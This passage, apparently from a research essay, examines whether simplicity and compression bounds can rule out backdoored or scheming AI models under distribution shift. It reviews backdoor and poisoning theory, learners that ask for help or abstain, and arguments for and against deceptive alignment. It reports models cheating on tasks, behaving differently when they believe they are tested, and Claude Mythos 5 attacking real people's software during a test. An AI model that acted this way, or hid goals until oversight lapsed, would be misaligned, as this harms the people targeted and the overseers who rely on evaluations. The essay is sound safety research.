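Experiments that change what a model believes about its situation give more direct evidence about behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Hobbhahn (2025) had earlier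 reported a similar effect in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*: removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared six models' choices in OpenAI's safety tests with their choices in comparable real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed its success rate substantially, raising it when the stated objective was correct and lowering it when the objective was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line said that the benchmark measured behaviour.

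A model can seriously misbehave even when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in simulated replays that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

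So awareness of tests changes behaviour at least sometimes, and the direction varies. These experiments show that P and Q can differ in a way that affects the model's behaviour, but none shows a model that behaves well in tests in order to misbehave later. The size of the effect is mostly unknown, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the report gives little information about whether those choices became better or worse.

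Building tests from real use is one way to reduce the shift. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from recent conversations with users, stripped of identifying details. This should bring P closer to Q, but only for the uses those conversations contain.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Models often do well on inputs unlike their training data, but the bound doesn't explain why, since the same bound holds for models that do badly on those inputs.

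Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Position* with a tiny language. Each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so it obeys two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers trained a transformer, the usual kind of language model, on these strings and then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which already break the second rule. Such prompts have zero probability in training, so what the model writes after them doesn't affect the training loss. The trained model still made the counts match 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, whereas an untrained model never did.

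They also trained two other models with extra examples, one set meant to encourage this behaviour and the other to discourage it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they matched the counts at very different rates. The 43.7% therefore reflects the *inductive bias* of training, its tendency to produce some solutions over others that fit equally well. The extra examples overrode that tendency without changing the loss.

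Reizinger and colleagues argue that researchers should study language models in what they call the *saturation regime*, where a model has reached the lowest possible test loss. Many models share that loss, and the remaining question is which one training produced. A compression bound cannot help answer it, because even unlimited data and no gap between empirical and population risk would not determine how the model behaves on inputs of probability zero.

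Much the same is true of inputs that are merely very rare, because they barely affect the average loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a distribution that has this ability and, as in a backdoor with a rare trigger, change it only after certain long prompts, where they swap the probabilities of the two most likely answers. The new distribution lacks the ability, yet it can be as close to the original as we like.

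*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks with equal loss can solve a problem in different ways internally, and that these differences determine how the networks behave on new kinds of input. It concludes that standard tests are not enough to show that a widely used model is safe, and that researchers need to understand which internal structures training produces.

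They borrow a partial account from *singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks. For Bayesian learning from n samples, the theory gives each region of similar solutions a score of roughly

n × loss + complexity × ln n

and the region with the lowest score is the most probable. Complexity here depends on how broad the region is, not on the length of a description. If one solution has a loss 0.001 nats higher than another but a complexity 10 units lower, it has the better score until n reaches about 117,000. A simple but unwanted solution can thus beat an accurate one for a while, even though the data favour the accurate one.

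When two solutions differ only on inputs that never occur under P, their losses are equal and the comparison depends only on their complexity. A theory that makes this comparison could in principle predict which solution training is likely to find. But the theory describes Bayesian learning, and ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the solutions with the highest Bayesian probability. Even a complete version would predict only what is likely, so it would not turn a bound under P into a bound under Q.

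## Can a bound that assumes no fixed distribution close the gap?

The Occam bound stops applying when the input distribution changes, because its proof assumes i.i.d. samples. But some of the oldest theorems about simplicity and prediction hold for any sequence of inputs, even one that an attacker chooses. These theorems are the strongest objection to the claim that simplicity guarantees nothing under distribution shift, because they also cover sequences full of triggers.

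### A limit on total loss

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns *Solomonoff induction*, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The learner predicts by a weighted vote of all possible programs rather than picking one rule, and each program's starting weight comes from a simplicity prior. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) proves the standard bound for labelled inputs such as refund requests.

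Suppose the shop's policy is a program of 100,000 bits that gives every request a definite answer. For each new request, the learner assigns "approve" a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight on programs that approve it. The shop then reveals the right answer, and the learner discards every program that got it wrong.

We count a mistake whenever the right answer had no more than half of the weight, so after each mistake the learner discards at least half of the weight that remains. The learner never discards the true program, so the total can't fall below that program's starting weight, 2^(−100,000). Since the total starts at 1 or less, it can halve at most 100,000 times, which limits the learner to 100,000 mistakes, however many requests arrive and whoever writes them.

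The general version uses the same log loss as the language-model bounds, measured in bits:

total loss ≤ description length of the true rule + total loss of the true rule itself

The last term is unavoidable noise, which is zero for a policy with definite answers. Each mistake adds at least one bit of loss, and a confident mistake adds more. If the learner gave the right answer a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is about 10 bits, so a limit of 100,000 bits on the total loss allows about 10,000 such mistakes. If the probability was one in a million, the loss is about 20 bits, and the same limit allows about 5,000.

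Suppose no letter so far has mentioned Lisbon. The learner has not yet ruled out programs that ignore the phrase "as agreed in Lisbon" or programs that treat it as decisive. If the true policy ignores the phrase and is 100 bits shorter for doing so, the backdoored program has only 2^(−100) times the weight of the true one and hardly affects the vote. But the shop may have made an agreement in Lisbon, in which case the true policy is the longer program. The learner then gets the first Lisbon letter wrong with near certainty, and it loses about 100 bits before it discards the shorter program. A budget of 100,000 bits allows a thousand such errors, and the theorem puts no limit on when they occur, so the learner could answer ten billion requests correctly before the first one.

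The impossibility results for changing inputs still stand, because this learner sees the right answer after every request, which the learners in those results did not. A deployed model with fixed parameters doesn't learn from its mistakes in this way, so a backdoored model can fail on every triggered request indefinitely.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a limit on total loss is good enough depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Paul Christiano distinguishes *low-stakes* from *high-stakes* settings. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions matter little, so people care only about average performance over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can do irreversible damage.

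Refunds are low-stakes. If a wrong refund costs $40, then 100,000 of them cost $4 million, which a company handling billions of requests might accept in exchange for a learner that recovers from every surprise. But if the same learner controlled a chemical plant, its first mistake might cause an explosion, and correcting the learner afterwards would be too late. When the stakes are high, a guarantee has to rule out the first serious error, whereas the Solomonoff bound limits only the total error.

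### Matching on average and matching everywhere

Solomonoff induction is also impossible to carry out, because no computer can run every program to completion. Bushnaq first replaces it with a version that considers only programs within fixed limits on length, time and memory. This version's total loss is at most the length of any program it considers plus that program's own total loss. The bound is useful if some efficient program predicts well, even if the true rule is too slow to run.

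Bushnaq then derives a similar bound for neural networks. The learner starts with a uniform distribution over all parameter settings in a large box and updates it after each label by Bayes' rule. Its prediction is an average over all the settings, weighted by how well they have predicted so far. For any particular setting w, any tolerance ε and any sequence of N inputs,

total loss ≤ C + N·ε + total loss of w

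C plays the role of description length. It is −log₂ of the share of the box whose settings match w, meaning that their log-probabilities never differ from w's by more than ε on any possible input. If that share is 2^(−100,000), C is 100,000 bits. With a million inputs and ε = 0.001 bits, the middle term adds another 1,000 bits. The proof resembles the one for programs. The matching settings hold a share 2^(−C) of the starting weight and never do much worse than w, so the average can't do much worse either.

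Bushnaq's bound works without a fixed distribution because it counts only settings whose predictions are close to the right ones on every possible input. The ordinary calculation in singular learning theory counts settings whose predictions are close *on average* over the training distribution. Suppose a backdoored setting has a trigger that appears in one request in a billion and adds 20 bits of loss each time. Its average loss rises by only 20 billionths of a bit, so the ordinary calculation counts it as a match. Bushnaq's calculation excludes it because its prediction is off by 20 bits on a triggered request.

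C should be the larger of the two description lengths when w itself predicts well, because fewer settings match everywhere than match on average. Bushnaq guesses the opposite, that C tends to be smaller. Suppose that settings matching on average fill 2^(−80,000) of the box and settings matching everywhere fill 2^(−100,000). Long training on ordinary requests will narrow the learner down to roughly the first group. On unfamiliar inputs it may then still lose about 20,000 bits, the difference between the two lengths, because training has not separated the settings that match everywhere from the backdoored ones.

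So the theorem doesn't count backdoored settings, but the learner still includes them. They keep their share of the vote until the learner sees a triggered request and its right answer. If they hold most of the weight when that request arrives, the learner gets it wrong. Ordinary training also produces one setting rather than an average over all of them, so if that setting has a backdoor, there are no others to outvote it.

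An operator can reduce C by restricting the inputs. Bushnaq's example is an image classifier that will never receive pictures above a certain brightness, so settings that misbehave only on brighter pictures can count as matches. The shop could likewise refuse letters over 500 words. Nobody has yet measured C for a real network, and Bushnaq leaves open whether existing sampling methods from singular learning theory could estimate it. Even a precise estimate would give a limit on total loss, which is enough only when the stakes are low.

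### Asking when plausible models disagree

A learner could avoid the first error by noticing that its surviving rules disagree and asking for help before it acts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a guarantee for such a learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The learner imitates a *demonstrator*, such as an experienced clerk, in a world that never restarts, so one bad action can change everything that follows.

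The imitator keeps a weight for each of its models of the demonstrator. Its top models are those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all models with larger weights, where α is a small number that people set in advance. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose. For example, suppose there are two top models, and one gives a 90% probability that the clerk will approve a request while the other gives 20%. The imitator approves with a probability of 20%, refuses with a probability of 10%, and asks the clerk with the remaining 70%. If one top model gives "approve" a probability of 100% and another gives "refuse" 100%, the imitator always asks.

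The true model gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take. The imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives an action, so it never takes such an action by itself as long as the true model stays in that set. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. Setting α to a thousandth of w makes this probability at least 99.9%. The imitator therefore passes the high-stakes test, because on any sequence of inputs it has a high probability of avoiding even the first forbidden action.

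Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are demanding. The imitator's models must include the true one exactly, a condition called *realizability*, which they concede is often infeasible. People must also set α without knowing w, and the paper offers no general method for estimating w.

The proven limits are also very loose. In a small simulation, an assistant at a travel agency learned to choose restaurant features for three clients, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The assistant had about half a million models of the employee it was imitating. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which needed a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The theorem on asking limits the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, and with equal starting weights this limit is about 2 × 10^50.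 The limit implies that questions become rarer in the long run, but we can't use it to explain why 487 were enough.

A further theorem limits how likely the imitator is to cause bad events that the demonstrator would cause only rarely, however bad those events are. In the travel example, though, this limit is below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than once in N tries, where N is a number with more than 10^19 digits.

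The choice of α also determines how the imitator treats backdoors. The imitator ignores a model whose weight is too small compared with the likelier ones, which under a simplicity prior means a model that is too many bits longer. If the true policy is the shortest program that fits the data, α can be about one in a thousand, and the imitator ignores programs more than about 10 bits longer. But if the true policy is 100 bits longer than the shortest fit, α has to be about 2^(−100) or lower, and the imitator must also consider many false programs of similar length. An if-then exception for almost any new phrase takes about 100 bits, so the imitator would ask about almost every letter that contained something new.

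### When a deceptive model has the higher prior

Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2021), presented this result in the AI Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The post describes the theorem as a limit on what *mesa-optimizers* could accomplish. Mesa-optimizers are learned models that pursue their own goals, such as a model of the demonstrator that predicts perfectly until a chosen moment and then predicts something harmful.

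Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who helped introduce the term, first objected that the result assumed the problem away, then withdrew the objection after another commenter, Rohin Shah, explained the set-up. Hubinger's later objection was about the prior. If many deceptive models all started with more weight than the true model, they could copy its predictions exactly until the imitator no longer used the true model, then all switch to harmful predictions at once.

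Cohen answered that copying can't push the true model out. Two models that make the same predictions keep the same ratio of weights, so a deceptive model can't gain weight relative to the true one by agreeing with it. If α is low enough to include the true model at the start, that model will almost certainly stay included, and any later betrayal will cause a disagreement and therefore a question. If α is too high, the plan could succeed, but the failure would come early. This answer is correct, but a higher prior for deceptive models may greatly increase the number of questions, even if α is low enough to preserve the guarantee.

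Christiano illustrated this with a hard case in which one of N models is true and each of N decisions could be catastrophic. On one decision, all the false models recommend the same catastrophic action, and only the true model disagrees. On each of the others, a single false model disagrees with all the rest, including the true one. The learner always sees one model against N − 1, so it can't tell the decisions apart and has to ask every time. Cohen agreed with the conclusion but called the case preposterous in the real world, where most false models would make an early mistake and drop out.

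Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a way to count the questions for a simplified learner with two possible actions and models that give definite answers. Let δ be a lower limit on the starting weight of the true model, and ε an upper limit on the combined weight of all malign models. The learner acts if one action leads the other by more than ε, since malign models can't have produced that lead alone. It also acts if the surviving models all agree. Otherwise it asks. At first, each question removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each removes at least one model of weight δ or more. The total number of questions is roughly

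log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

For a true policy of 100,000 bits, δ is 2^(−100,000). If malign models together have a thousand times that weight, the learner needs about 101,000 questions. This replaces the Solomonoff learner's 100,000 possible mistakes with a similar number of questions, which is a large improvement when mistakes are catastrophic and a clerk's time is cheap.

But the second term grows exponentially with the number of bits by which a treacherous model is shorter than the intended one, so even a small difference can make it very large. Christiano would not have been surprised if, among models of a trillion bits, the intended one took 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The ratio ε/δ would then be about 2^100, and the learner would need around 10^30 questions. Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter. They did not settle this, and *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*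 points out that nobody knows how to prove that a mesa-optimizer must be more complex than a plain hypothesis.

Two practical objections apply even if the ratio is small. Hubinger argued that ordinary training resembles choosing the single most probable model, which leaves no second model to compare it with. Kosoy suggested approximating the set of plausible models by training several networks from different random starting points, but Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. Poisoned data makes this worse, since every network trained on the same 250 poisoned documents may learn the same backdoor, in which case comparing the networks would not reveal it.

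Christiano also asked whether it is always safe to stop and wait. If many systems rely on the same method, an unusual event could make all of them stop for advice at once. Waiting is acceptable for a system that issues refunds but not for a self-driving car on a motorway.

### Declining to answer

The imitator needs a prior and someone to ask. Another approach needs neither, but lets the learner abstain on some test inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the learner labelled examples from P and a batch of unlabelled test inputs to classify. The test inputs may come from a different distribution Q or from an attacker who has seen the trained model.

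Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches the same class for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a chosen fraction of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining test inputs. It stops when it finds no such classifier.

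This works well against a common trigger. If a tenth of the new letters contain the Lisbon phrase, the clean model and its backdoored twin agree on the old letters and disagree on many of the new ones. Whichever twin training produced, the other is a rival, and the learner abstains on letters where their answers differ. It doesn't need to know which twin is right. If the true rule is in the class and hasn't changed, then with high probability the learner errs on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs from Q and abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs from P, where

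ε ≈ √(8d · ln(2n) / n)

Here the algorithm uses n labelled examples and n unlabelled ones. The capacity of the class, d, is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. At most 2^100,000 models have descriptions of 100,000 bits or fewer, so their d is at most 100,000. With a million labelled requests, the formula gives an ε of more than 100%. To bring ε down to 1%, the shop would need about 200 billion labelled requests and as many unlabelled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes, so the need for so many examples isn't due only to this algorithm.

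Even then, the guarantee only limits the error rate. If one letter in a million contains the trigger, no rival disagrees with the model often enough for Rejectron to reject that letter, so the model answers it. Rejectron will probably catch an attacker who sends the same error thousands of times, but it may miss one who needs only a single success. The learner also needs the whole batch before it can answer any of it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a class as simple as intervals on a line becomes impossible to learn when inputs arrive one at a time, even with immediate feedback. The attacker can keep choosing points in the gap where the boundary might be.

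The shop could try to avoid every error by abstaining whenever any rival disagrees. But the if-then construction produces a rival for almost every new letter. If the class contains these rivals, the learner would be no better than a lookup table, answering little beyond the requests it had already seen.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) applies a similar idea to the whole test distribution. Its learner either rejects the test distribution or outputs a classifier that, with high probability, has an error rate of at most ε on it. To prevent the learner from always rejecting, the paper requires it to accept with high probability when the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

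One of their tests compares *moments*, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates. If all moments up to some degree nearly match between the training and test distributions, then two low-degree polynomials that are close on the training distribution are also close on the test distribution. If such polynomials approximate a classifier well enough, its accuracy therefore carries over to the test distribution. This test avoids computing the discrepancy between the distributions, for which all known algorithms took exponential time even in basic cases. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) later gave an efficient test for a localized version of the discrepancy.

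Klivans and colleagues prove positive results for simple classes, such as decision trees and *halfspaces* (which separate inputs with a flat boundary), when the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. For some richer classes, they prove that any such learner needs time exponential in the number of coordinates, although faster algorithms exist when the distribution stays fixed. Language models are far outside the classes that the positive results cover. The learner may also still make errors at a rate of ε on a distribution it accepts, so a rare trigger can pass this test too.

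### Hiding the trigger from the model

The remaining approach limits what the model can read, so that a trigger outside that text can't affect its answer. Yang and colleagues' paper on recursive language models compares two ways of solving a problem in steps. An ordinary *chain-of-thought* model writes its steps in one growing text and can read all of it at every step. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, solves it there, and passes only the answer back.

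Yang and colleagues prove that a recursive model that answers correctly throughout its training data is also correct on every new sequence whose visible contexts all appeared in training. They assume that the right answer to each subproblem depends only on the text in its own context. When the model receives a context from training again, it gives the same answer, which is still correct. The theorem has no failure probability and allows no errors, so it rules out even the first harmful error on the inputs it covers.

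A preference for short descriptions gives no such protection to a model that reads everything, because the shortest rule may be a shortcut. Yang and colleagues prove that if the model finds a rule shorter than every rule that fits the data using only visible contexts, it must answer some familiar subproblem wrongly when the surrounding text changes.

Their experiments used small transformers that evaluated arithmetic expressions modulo 10. Both kinds of model were almost perfect on calculations up to the longest length in training. On calculations two to two and a half times that length, the recursive model was right 98.6% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 10.6%. Yang and colleagues also planted shortcuts that gave the right answer in training but not in the test. In one case, the final answer in training always matched a number from an earlier step. The chain-of-thought model's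 accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the shortcut's answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive model had no access to the earlier number and scored 87.3%.

That 87.3% is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover new subproblems. The recursive model also declined to 76.4% on the longest calculations, at more than five times the training length, where some individual contexts were longer than any in training.

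The shop could use the same principle by splitting its system in two. One part would read each letter and fill in a form with the price band, the age of the item and whether there is a receipt. The other would decide from the form alone. If the form can be filled in 1,000 ways, the shop can check the second part's answer to every one, and no phrase in a letter can then change how that part answers a given form. But a backdoor in the first part could record a nonexistent receipt whenever a letter mentions Lisbon, and the theorem doesn't cover that part because almost every letter is new.

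## What follows for simplicity arguments about hidden goals?

A model with a rare backdoor can satisfy every guarantee about average error, but training may still be unlikely to produce one. If training tends to produce models with short descriptions, and a backdoor makes a description longer, then most trained models should have no backdoor. Researchers have applied this kind of argument to *hidden goals*, which are aims that produce good behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. Some conclude that simplicity makes hidden goals unlikely, and others that it makes them the default.

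### The same bits as prior odds

Suppose training picks a model at random from those that fit the data, with probabilities given by a simplicity prior. Training is then 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely to pick a clean refund model as an otherwise identical model with a backdoor that adds 100 bits. Letters without the phrase "as agreed in Lisbon" never change these odds, however many there are, because both models answer them identically.

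In a compression bound, the same bits are almost invisible.

| Extra bits | Rise in the refund model's limit (percentage points) | Rise in the bound for a billion-parameter language model (nats per token) | Prior odds against the longer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0007 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,024 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10^30 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 10^3,010 to 1 |

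A compression-based bound barely changes when a model has a backdoor, so a good bound is not evidence that the model has none. This insensitivity is also no reason to think that backdoors are likely.

The factor of 2^100 applies to one particular twin, but there are many possible triggers and responses. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the trigger–response pairs add up to at most 1, so all the twins together have at most 2^(−c) times the weight of the clean model, where c is the length of the instruction that combines the parts. If c is 75 bits, this fraction is tiny. But in a code where a single leading bit marks an if-then description, c is practically zero, and the twins together could have as much weight as the clean model. Most of those exceptions would be harmless. Still, the odds against *some* exception depend on how many bits the code uses to express "if", which its designer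 chooses.

Data that contain the trigger can also reverse the odds. By the cautious estimate for the poisoning experiments, a backdoor shortens the encoding of 250 poisoned documents by at least 2,500 bits. If it adds 100 bits to the model, the backdoored model is at least 2^2,400 times more likely than the clean one.

### The hidden goal as an exception

One argument that hidden goals are unlikely is based on viewing them as a kind of backdoor. To behave well in training, a model with a hidden goal needs everything a good model needs, plus a test for whether training is over and a second aim to pursue when it is. Its description is therefore longer, so a simplicity prior gives it a lower probability.

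The argument's weak point is its assumption that a backdoored model's description has to include a clean model's. The if-then construction puts an upper limit on the length of the backdoored model's description, but there might be a shorter description that doesn't use the clean model. If the clean refund model ignores the Lisbon phrase, we can also describe it as the backdoored model applied to each letter with the phrase deleted, so its description is at most about a hundred bits longer than the backdoored model's. These constructions show only that the two lengths are close, not which is greater.

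The answer is obvious for the refund model, because a policy that doesn't mention Lisbon is shorter than one that does. It is much less obvious when the good behaviour is complicated and the hidden goal is simple.

### A short goal that reproduces good behaviour

Hubinger (2022), in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that a hidden goal can make a model's description shorter. The talk considers *deceptively aligned* models, or *schemers*, which behave well in training so that they can pursue another aim later. It assumes training so thorough that any successful model fully understands what its developers want. A schemer and a model that shares the developers' values would then behave alike in training, so the outcome depends on which kind of model training favours.

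Hubinger compares three kinds of model to three people who obey the Bible. An internally aligned model is like Jesus Christ, who obeys because he has the same values as God. A corrigibly aligned model is like Martin Luther, who obeys because he wants to find out what the Bible says and do it. A deceptively aligned model is like Blaise Pascal, who obeys because he is afraid of hell.

In the simplest version of the argument, each model consists of a picture of the world, a procedure for planning, and an objective. All three kinds need roughly the same picture and the same procedure, so their descriptions differ only in the objective:

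- The internally aligned model has to contain the developers' whole objective.
- The corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer to what the developers want, precise enough to be right in every training situation.
- The deceptive model needs only some long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and the simplest one will do.

As the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the first two descriptions get longer, but the deceptive model's doesn't. The deceptive model infers how to behave from the information it has about training. Hubinger argues that this reasoning takes computing time whenever the model runs but doesn't lengthen the description, because the parameters don't have to store its conclusions.

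If the developers' objective takes 10,000 bits and the simplest long-term goal takes 50, a simplicity prior favours the schemer by a factor of 2^9,950. Hubinger measures this kind of deficit in bits "underwater". A modest change, such as combining several models, might correct a deficit of 10 bits, but with a deficit of 10,000 developers might have to redesign training fundamentally. Hubinger doesn't know which figure is closer to the real one.

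If someone can reliably fool the schemer, that limits how much longer the description of a well-behaved system needs to be. Suppose a preamble of 60 characters, or 480 bits, always convinces the schemer that training is still going on. Putting this preamble before every input gives a system that behaves well everywhere, and its description is only about 500 bits longer than the schemer's, so the gap can't be 10,000 bits. But a 500-bit gap would still decisively favour the schemer under a simplicity prior, and the well-behaved system would still contain the hidden goal.

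### How many bits would a hidden goal save?

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but doubts that those goals are much simpler. Simplicity is also hard to measure. Hubinger uses the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm as code, which depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most a constant, but Carlsmith points out that it's unclear when such constants matter. If two goals differ by only 50 bits, the choice of language could easily determine which one counts as simpler. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that a network uses for an algorithm, since parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

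Carlsmith then estimates the saving. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so leaving out honesty would save at most about a millionth of the model. But a schemer can't leave it out, because it has to know what honesty is to pass as honest. It can save only the extra parameters that would turn the concept into a goal.

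A more complex goal may take very few extra bits to specify. If the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, a goal could be "pursue the concept at this location". A pointer to location 15 takes 4 bits and a pointer to location 125,355 takes 17, so choosing the simpler goal saves 13 bits. Even with 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, a pointer to any one of them needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

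A 50-bit saving is negligible as a share of the model's capacity, just as it would be in a compression bound, but as prior odds it is a factor of about a quadrillion. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that training picks models with probabilities proportional to their simplicity, so the share is the relevant figure in that analysis. Hubinger's argument depends on the odds, and so does the argument that a 100-bit exception makes backdoors unlikely. Anyone who makes that second argument therefore cannot consistently dismiss a 50-bit saving as trivial.

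Carlsmith also questions whether a schemer differs from a non-schemer only in the length of its goals. A schemer has to reason about when to play along and when to stop, and this may take parameters as well as time. And if training strongly favours simple goals whatever route it takes, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen because that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith finds this implausible. If the goals that training makes prominent are simpler to adopt, then so is the intended goal.

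### Counting functions and counting algorithms

A related argument is based on the number of goals rather than their simplicity. Many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while only a few specific goals lead to good behaviour without scheming, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning falsely implies that neural networks should always overfit, since there are many more ways to fit the training data and fail on new data than to fit both. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that answer those 992 correctly has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get most other problems wrong.

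Bad solutions are also easy to reach. Belrose and Pope describe experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues in which an ordinarily trained network scored 98.5% on test data. Some networks with nearby parameters fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing would score 50%. Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities are equally probable when we have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

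Hubinger replied in the comments that the parody counts functions, which are complete lists of inputs and outputs, when it should count the algorithms that compute them. Suppose coin tosses write a program on an endless tape, much as in the proof of Kraft's inequality. A fraction 2^(−n) of all tapes then begin with a given n-bit program, whatever the later bits are. Memorizing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, at about 14 bits per answer, while a rule for addition might take a few hundred. A far larger fraction of tapes therefore begin with the rule than with the table, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks learn to add.

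The same method still gives an argument for deception. Let a be the length in bits of the simplest aligned objective, l the number of bits that make an objective long-term, and b the number of further bits that specify which long-term objective it is. Suppose a = 60, l = 40 and b = 30. Any one deceptive objective takes 70 bits, so it's about a thousand times less likely than the aligned one. But there are 2^30 of them, and their combined weight is 2^(−40), about a million times that of the aligned objective. Deceptive objectives are together more likely than the aligned one whenever l is less than a, even if each one is longer.

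One of the essay's authors answered that this is no longer indifference, because it builds in a strong preference for short programs, and that networks don't search through programs on a tape. Hubinger agreed that the assumptions could be wrong and defended the formal version as a check on the reasoning. Another commenter noticed that the formal version allows only one objective on the aligned side. Many objectives, such as wanting something that closely tracks reward, might be imperfect without being deceptive, and their weights also add up. Hubinger accepted this. Without an estimate of how much these other objectives weigh, l < a doesn't show that most of the weight is on schemers.

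Carlsmith, also replying to Belrose and Pope, argued that the failure of the overfitting argument doesn't refute every counting argument. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, and all we know is that Bob ate at one of them. It's reasonable to guess that he ate at a Chinese one. That guess is still reasonable if we learn that he chose golf last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. We would need evidence about his taste in food to change it. Similarly, the absence of overfitting shows that training favours some kinds of model over others, but not whether it favours schemers. If it favours simple models, we still have to ask whether schemers are simple.

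Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by suggesting that a network could be simpler if it fit the training data and gave a constant answer everywhere else. Carlsmith objects that fitting the data and then switching to a different function doesn't sound simple. This is the exception argument again, and it works against the parody because the network would need the switch as well as the rule for the training data. Hubinger's schemer avoids the objection because it follows one goal throughout.

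Belrose and Pope think there is direct evidence against scheming and put its probability at 0.1% or less. They point out that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. This bias makes abrupt switches harder to learn but does not prevent them, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to overcome it for a short trigger string.

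### Fast computation as a counterweight

Hubinger's schemer saves description length by working out good behaviour each time, which makes it slower. A *speed prior* favours models that need less computation, so it works against this kind of deception.

Suppose an honest model stores 10,000 bits of values, and a schemer stores a 50-bit goal and takes a million extra steps to work out how to behave. The schemer is 9,950 bits shorter. If the prior counts every 100 steps as one bit, the extra steps add 10,000 bits, so the prior slightly favours the honest model. A smaller penalty on computation would favour the schemer. A model that stores good values and also checks whether it is time to betray them is both longer and slower than the honest model, so the prior favours the honest model however it weighs length against computation.

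Hubinger doesn't expect this to solve the problem, because strong pressure for speed seems to make models worse. The evidence in his talk comes from translation networks of different sizes. As network size increased, error on new text rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern called *double descent*. The peak came at about the smallest size that could fit the training data, and a strong speed prior would favour a model of that size. At the extreme, such priors tend to favour lookup tables.

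The smallest network that fits the data is also the shortest in a code that uses the same number of bits for every parameter, so the experiment counts against that crude measure of simplicity as much as against speed. Hubinger's explanation is that larger networks can learn algorithms that would be simpler if rewritten as code, even though these algorithms take more parameters and more computation.

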